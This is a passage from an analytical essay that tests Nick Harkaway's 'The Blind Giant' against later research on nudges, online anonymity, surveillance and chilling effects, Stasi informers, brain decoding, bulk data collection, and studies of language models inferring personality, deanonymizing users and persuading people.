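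Harkaway therefore conceded too much in thinking that society could get more organs only by giving people less practice in deciding. It is doubtful that presuming consent yields more organs, and the trade may be unnecessary anyway. In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein also found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they simply had to choose. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that asking people can work almost as well as deciding for them. Thaler and Sunstein themselves, in the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, preferred prompting people to choose over presuming their consent.

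Nudges in general may be weaker than either side supposed. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in the journal PNAS and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers tend to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. After correcting for this, they put the average at 0.04, with an uncertainty range that extended to zero. They added that effects varied widely, so some nudges may still work well. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided this bias by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. The nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

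A government that changes the behaviour of only one or two people in a hundred has little control over the public. But defaults can have large effects when nobody asks people to choose again later. Britain began enrolling workers in pensions automatically in October 2012, and the share of eligible employees saving in one rose from 55% that year to 88% in 2021. Most people are probably better off for it, though many of them have never decided how much to save. This supports Harkaway's argument better than organ donation does. It is much harder to establish whether such policies make people worse at deciding other things, and his claim that they do remains mostly a plausible guess.

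Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) later used the term "boosting" for the alternative Harkaway wanted. Boosting means improving people's ability to decide for themselves, for example by teaching them to read medical statistics.

### Anonymity and the man behind the glass

Harkaway also feared that deindividuation stops people exercising judgement. A Goodreads reviewer of *The Blind Giant* in 2019 took the term to mean acting in a way you wouldn't if people knew who you were, and found it useful that Harkaway applied it to the internet.

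The classic experiments seemed to support the idea. Philip Zimbardo (1969) found that women in hoods gave other people longer electric shocks than women wearing name tags did. (The shocks were fake.) Ed Diener and colleagues (1976) secretly watched more than 1,300 trick-or-treaters after an adult had told them to take one sweet each. Of the children who came alone and gave their names, 8% took extra, compared with 57% of those who came anonymously in groups.

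Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (1998) then combined 60 studies and found little support for the theory. Anonymous people in groups mostly did what seemed normal in their situation, whether or not wider society approved. In an experiment by Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing (1979), women dressed as nurses gave milder shocks when they were anonymous. *070 alienated*, a set of university course slides, contrasts the loss of inhibitions with a shift towards "more salient norms". Guanxiong Huang and Kang Li (2016) reviewed later experiments on online groups and also found that anonymity tended to make people conform more.

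Real names don't guarantee good behaviour either. Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey (2016) analysed more than 500,000 comments on a German petition site and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than those who didn't. Many of them presumably thought they were in the right and wanted credit for their comments.

In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Harkaway describes an official behind security glass who has to follow a script whatever the story of the person on the other side. The official's superiors also believe that only strict adherence to the system is fair, so nobody takes personal responsibility. Harkaway calls this a "blameless loop". He compares the official partly to the guards in Zimbardo's 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which student volunteers playing guards mistreated others playing prisoners.

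Later research has weakened the comparison. Six months after the book came out, Haslam and Reicher argued in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012) that such cruelty may come from identifying with authorities who present it as virtuous, rather than from blind conformity to a role. Material in the experiment's archive has since shown that the experimenters directly encouraged the guards to act tough.

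But Harkaway's account of the office doesn't depend on Zimbardo. His official is too restrained rather than unrestrained, and follows a norm that the whole organisation regards as fair, which is close to what Postmes and Spears would predict. This also suggests a different remedy, because making officials wear name badges would do little good if the rules still forbade them to use their judgement. Similarly, in an abusive forum, changing what members regard as normal may help more than finding out who they are.

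### Opening the post

Harkaway's remedy is engagement. One early Goodreads reviewer of *The Blind Giant* took his main advice to be to improve our critical thinking, ask ourselves and one another hard questions, and join in debates. The book ends with activities meant to help, which one reader tried and found fun. Another reader thought the conclusion slightly favoured engaging with the physical world over the virtual one. Harkaway also writes about his tai chi lessons, in which trying to hit the teacher was "like trying to put handcuffs on a trout".

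Harkaway compares switching off the internet to leaving the post unopened. That fits somebody who ignores everything, but Castelo's volunteers did something more sensible. They could still use the internet on their computers, so they were more like people who collect the post once a day instead of standing by the letterbox.

The Goodreads reader who wondered whether avoiding Facebook made her disengaged had stayed off other networks because they seemed badly designed compared with Ravelry, a knitting site she belonged to. She considered calling herself "selectively engaged", but worried this sounded as if she wanted to hear only from people who agreed with her. But Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing what to ignore is an essential skill online, because nobody can evaluate everything that competes for their attention. Someone who leaves Facebook for good reasons has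 made a deliberate and informed decision, which meets Harkaway's own standard. However, he also wants people to take part in how society governs technology, and her absence doesn't change how Facebook treats the people who stay.

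## What surveillance by companies and states does to people

Harkaway worried about what companies and governments could do by combining the large amount of information users give Facebook with other data. In May 2012 he told Ash about a "slightly crude" study of Twitter, which found that people were keen on Monday, delighted on Tuesday and then less and less happy until the weekend. A company could use this pattern to choose the best day to launch a product. He said that anyone who combined such findings with what Facebook and Google held on individuals would probably know more about people's thinking than they did themselves.

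The study may have been cruder than Harkaway thought. Peter Dodds and colleagues (2011) analysed billions of tweets and found that people were happiest around the weekend and least happy early in the week. Facebook also tried to alter moods. For a week in January 2012, it hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. Adam Kramer and colleagues (2014) reported that the users' own posts shifted in the same direction as their feeds, but only by about one word in a thousand. Facebook had used the kind of power Harkaway feared, but with very little effect.

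The Independent's account of The Blind Giant emphasizes abuse by states and corporations, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction found in the book a hope of escaping corporate power. Harkaway's later remarks on surveillance fit The Independent's account much better.

### After Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about mass surveillance by the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Under one programme, PRISM, the NSA obtained data from companies including Google and Facebook. The state could therefore use the same collections of data that had worried Harkaway a year earlier.

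By 2017 Harkaway had become much blunter. In an interview that year, he said surveillance is "always and forever" about control. He accepted that the authorities might watch particular people to prevent crime, but he rejected mass data collection. He warned that predicting people's behaviour from data undermines the rational choice on which democracies and markets rest.

His novel *Gnomon* (2017) makes the same argument. It is set in a near-future Britain where citizens vote constantly and a supposedly benign system watches everything they do. A woman who has tried to live outside the system dies while the authorities are reading her mind, and a loyal inspector investigates her death.

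In 2019 Peper asked Harkaway what people misunderstand about surveillance, and he brought up the common argument that those with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. He replied that everyone has something to hide but "you just don't know what it is yet". It might be an illness that hasn't shown itself, an inclination to join a union, or a fondness for the video game Fortnite that an employer would draw conclusions from. He thought it more important that surveillance changes people's behaviour whatever it uncovers.

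### What the data give away

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, tested how well a computer could judge personality. The researchers had 86,220 volunteers fill in a personality questionnaire, then predicted their answers from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. Only a husband or wife came close to the computer, according to Stanford University (2015).

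This comparison cannot show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because it treats their own answers as correct. More relevantly, the study also tested how well personality estimates predicted outcomes including drug use, political attitudes and health. For some outcomes, the computer's estimate predicted better than the person's own. That partly supports what Harkaway told Ash, though asking people whether they smoke would still be more reliable than inferring it from the computer's estimate of their personality.

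Language models can make such guesses from ordinary writing without being trained to. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts and estimated their personalities, with correlations of about 0.3. The 2015 system did better, but those two models are now old, and anyone can use their successors.

It may be easier to discover people's names than their characters. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that publicly available models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people. It advises anyone who posts under a lasting username to assume that others can identify them, and warns that the risk grows with every small detail they reveal. It also argues that AI companies probably cannot prevent this, because each step looks like harmless searching or summarising. This is good evidence for Harkaway's first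 reply, because someone who mentioned an illness on a forum ten years ago under a pseudonym had no way of knowing that a machine would one day be able to identify them.

Using such knowledge to change people's minds is harder. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's existing opinion, age or party, shifted opinions by an average of only 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

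*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on this as conflicting and cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details, persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did. Personal data may also help an AI persuade people in ways other than improving its arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which personalisation made users more likely to regard an AI as a friend than as a tool, and people may be less wary of a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models far less personal data than the years of messages and searches that a large company holds.

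A further difficulty with Harkaway's warning about rational choice is that people can be predictable because they are rational. A shop that expects to sell umbrellas when it rains has not undermined anybody's judgement. The danger comes when a company predicts people's mistakes and arranges things to profit from them, which is closer to his complaint about nudging.

### Looking up dirty bombs

Researchers call the behaviour in Harkaway's second reply the chilling effect, which means that people hold back from lawful speech or action because somebody may be watching. Courts and scholars had long doubted that anyone could measure it, because nobody can count what people decide not to do.

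The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used Snowden's disclosures to study how surveillance affects what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), he looked at 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he chose using the US Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the views in the months before the disclosures and another to those in the months after, and measured the gap between the two.

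Monthly views immediately dropped by about 30%. The article on Hamas distorted this figure because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Excluding that article, the drop was just under 25%, and monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000 a month.

Part of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism. Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia fell by 15% at the same time, so Penney estimated that about ten percentage points remained to be explained. Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, lost only 2% of their traffic, which could easily be chance. The comparison with articles about security agencies was less clear, because they lost 19% in one analysis and 7% in another, and neither figure was statistically significant.

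In *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a reviewer for The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but noted that he had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to their phones. That shift explains the slow decline better than the sudden drop. Some of the fall may also reflect fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened two months before the disclosures.

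Penney has since made larger claims. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, from his 2025 book on the subject, he writes of "tens of millions of people, maybe more". The 48 articles he studied cannot support that number, because the immediate drop was less than a million views a month and page views don't measure how many people were reading.

Other researchers have also found an effect, usually a small one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker estimated that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, cite a 2025 study by Penney and colleagues that found fewer views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps after the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. In their own survey of 898 Swiss internet users, people who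 noticed more data collection said they held back more online. Neither a strong need to be online nor pressure from friends weakened the link.

Experiments are more convincing because they select at random who is prompted to think about surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive subjects over six weeks. Each article had two versions, only one of which mentioned data collection. For example, one version of an article on American abortion bans reported a new ban, while the other described women deleting their period-tracking apps in case someone used the data against them. After reading about data collection, participants rated their comfort with giving an opinion 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and their odds of being comfortable looking the subject up fell by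 13%. Participants who happened to receive more of the versions about data collection were not consistently less comfortable than the others, but this comparison was weak because everyone received many of them.

The effect is probably more serious where the state punishes its critics. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded some of them that the government might see what they did online. Those who were reminded were about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The difference was about six points among people who followed foreign media, who probably had the most to say, and about one point among the rest. Promising people that encryption would protect their answers made no detectable difference.

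Averages are also a poor guide to how surveillance affects people whom a government has singled out. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 on a UN study of activists and journalists in 84 countries who had been targets of digital surveillance. Gina Romero, who wrote the study, argued that surveillance damages organisations as well as individuals, because members need to trust one another over many years.

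Harkaway told Peper that surveillance can make people "more cautious or more rash", and there is some evidence for the second. Festic and colleagues cite a study of Hong Kong after its 2020 national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more than others did, but this fear led them to guard their privacy and take a larger part in politics. Harkaway's own example, a fruit-seller who set himself on fire, was weaker. This was presumably Mohamed Bouazizi, whose death began the Tunisian revolution. He was protesting because officials had confiscated his goods, which had little to do with surveillance.

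### How many East Germans were informers

Harkaway also told Peper that "basically one-third of the population" of East Germany had spied on the rest. This is far too high. The Stasi Records Archive estimates that the secret police had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, a little over 1% of the country's some 16 million people. Including the Stasi's roughly 91,000 staff, the share is still less than 2%. Harkaway may have confused the number of people who spied with the number who had Stasi files, which is commonly given as about six million.

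Harkaway added that many informers were horrified when the files came out, because they did not remember informing. The novelist Christa Wolf, for example, said in 1993 that she had repressed the memory of her meetings with the Stasi around 1960. But informers had a motive to say they had forgotten, as Harkaway partly acknowledged, and a few cases would not show that such forgetting was "weirdly common".

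The correct figure arguably strengthens his general point, because it means a government can do lasting harm without recruiting a third of the population as informers. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared East German counties with different numbers of informers. In counties where the Stasi had spied more intensively, people still trusted one another and their institutions less after reunification, and they earned less.

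### Reading images from the brain

The mind-reading in *Gnomon* goes back to Harkaway's worry in 2012 about what the state might do with brain scanners. He told Ash that researchers were even trying to read dreams.

Methods of decoding brain scans have improved a great deal since then. Paul Scotti and colleagues (2024) reconstructed recognisable versions of photographs that people were looking at in a scanner. They needed an hour of data from each new person, while earlier systems had needed dozens of hours. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) recovered the gist of stories that people heard or silently told themselves. Their volunteers first had to spend 16 hours in the scanner, and could defeat the system by counting or thinking about animals.

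Brain implants can pick up exact words. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the brains of four people with severe paralysis to decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The system could also detect numbers when participants counted in their heads without being asked to say anything. The researchers therefore added a lock that opened only when the user thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

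Legislators have begun to act, but mostly against companies. Colorado and California added brain data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but neither was written with police interrogations in mind. Chile went further in 2021 by protecting brain activity in its constitution, and its Supreme Court later ordered an American company to delete a former senator's brain data. UNESCO's member states adopted non-binding ethical guidelines in November 2025. Britain has relied on its general data protection and human rights law.

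In 2010, two years before Harkaway's book, India's Supreme Court ruled that police could not use brain tests on suspects without their consent. Police had already been using the tests, which were scientifically dubious. The court set a limit without waiting for the tests to improve, which is the approach Harkaway wanted.

### The case for bulk collection

In 2017 Harkaway held that the state may watch suspects but not everybody. The best argument against this is that the authorities must find out who the suspects are before they can watch them. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined this in his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). His team had access to secret material and studied about 60 cases in which the intelligence agencies had used data collected in bulk. He concluded that the operational case was proven for intercepting communications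 in bulk, acquiring bulk records of who contacted whom, and holding large sets of personal data. Other methods could sometimes achieve the same results, but they were often slower, more expensive or more dangerous. He found the case for hacking equipment in bulk plausible but not yet proven.

Anderson's review is strong evidence that bulk collection is useful, but it does not settle whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy, which the government had not asked him to judge. Not every programme is useful, either: in 2014 an American oversight board could not find one case in which the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

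Parliament sided with the agencies in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which permits bulk collection but requires both a minister and a senior judge to approve the warrants. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception can be lawful, but that Britain's earlier system had lacked proper safeguards. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 and loosened the rules for data sets in which people can expect little or no privacy. The law thus relies on supervision rather than on the line Harkaway draws between suspects and everyone else. If people hold back simply because they know about the collection, a judge's approval may not reassure them much.

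Companies sometimes resist government surveillance. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers, reportedly because the government had demanded access. Apple avoided building a way in, but left those customers with less protection. In the United States, Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026.
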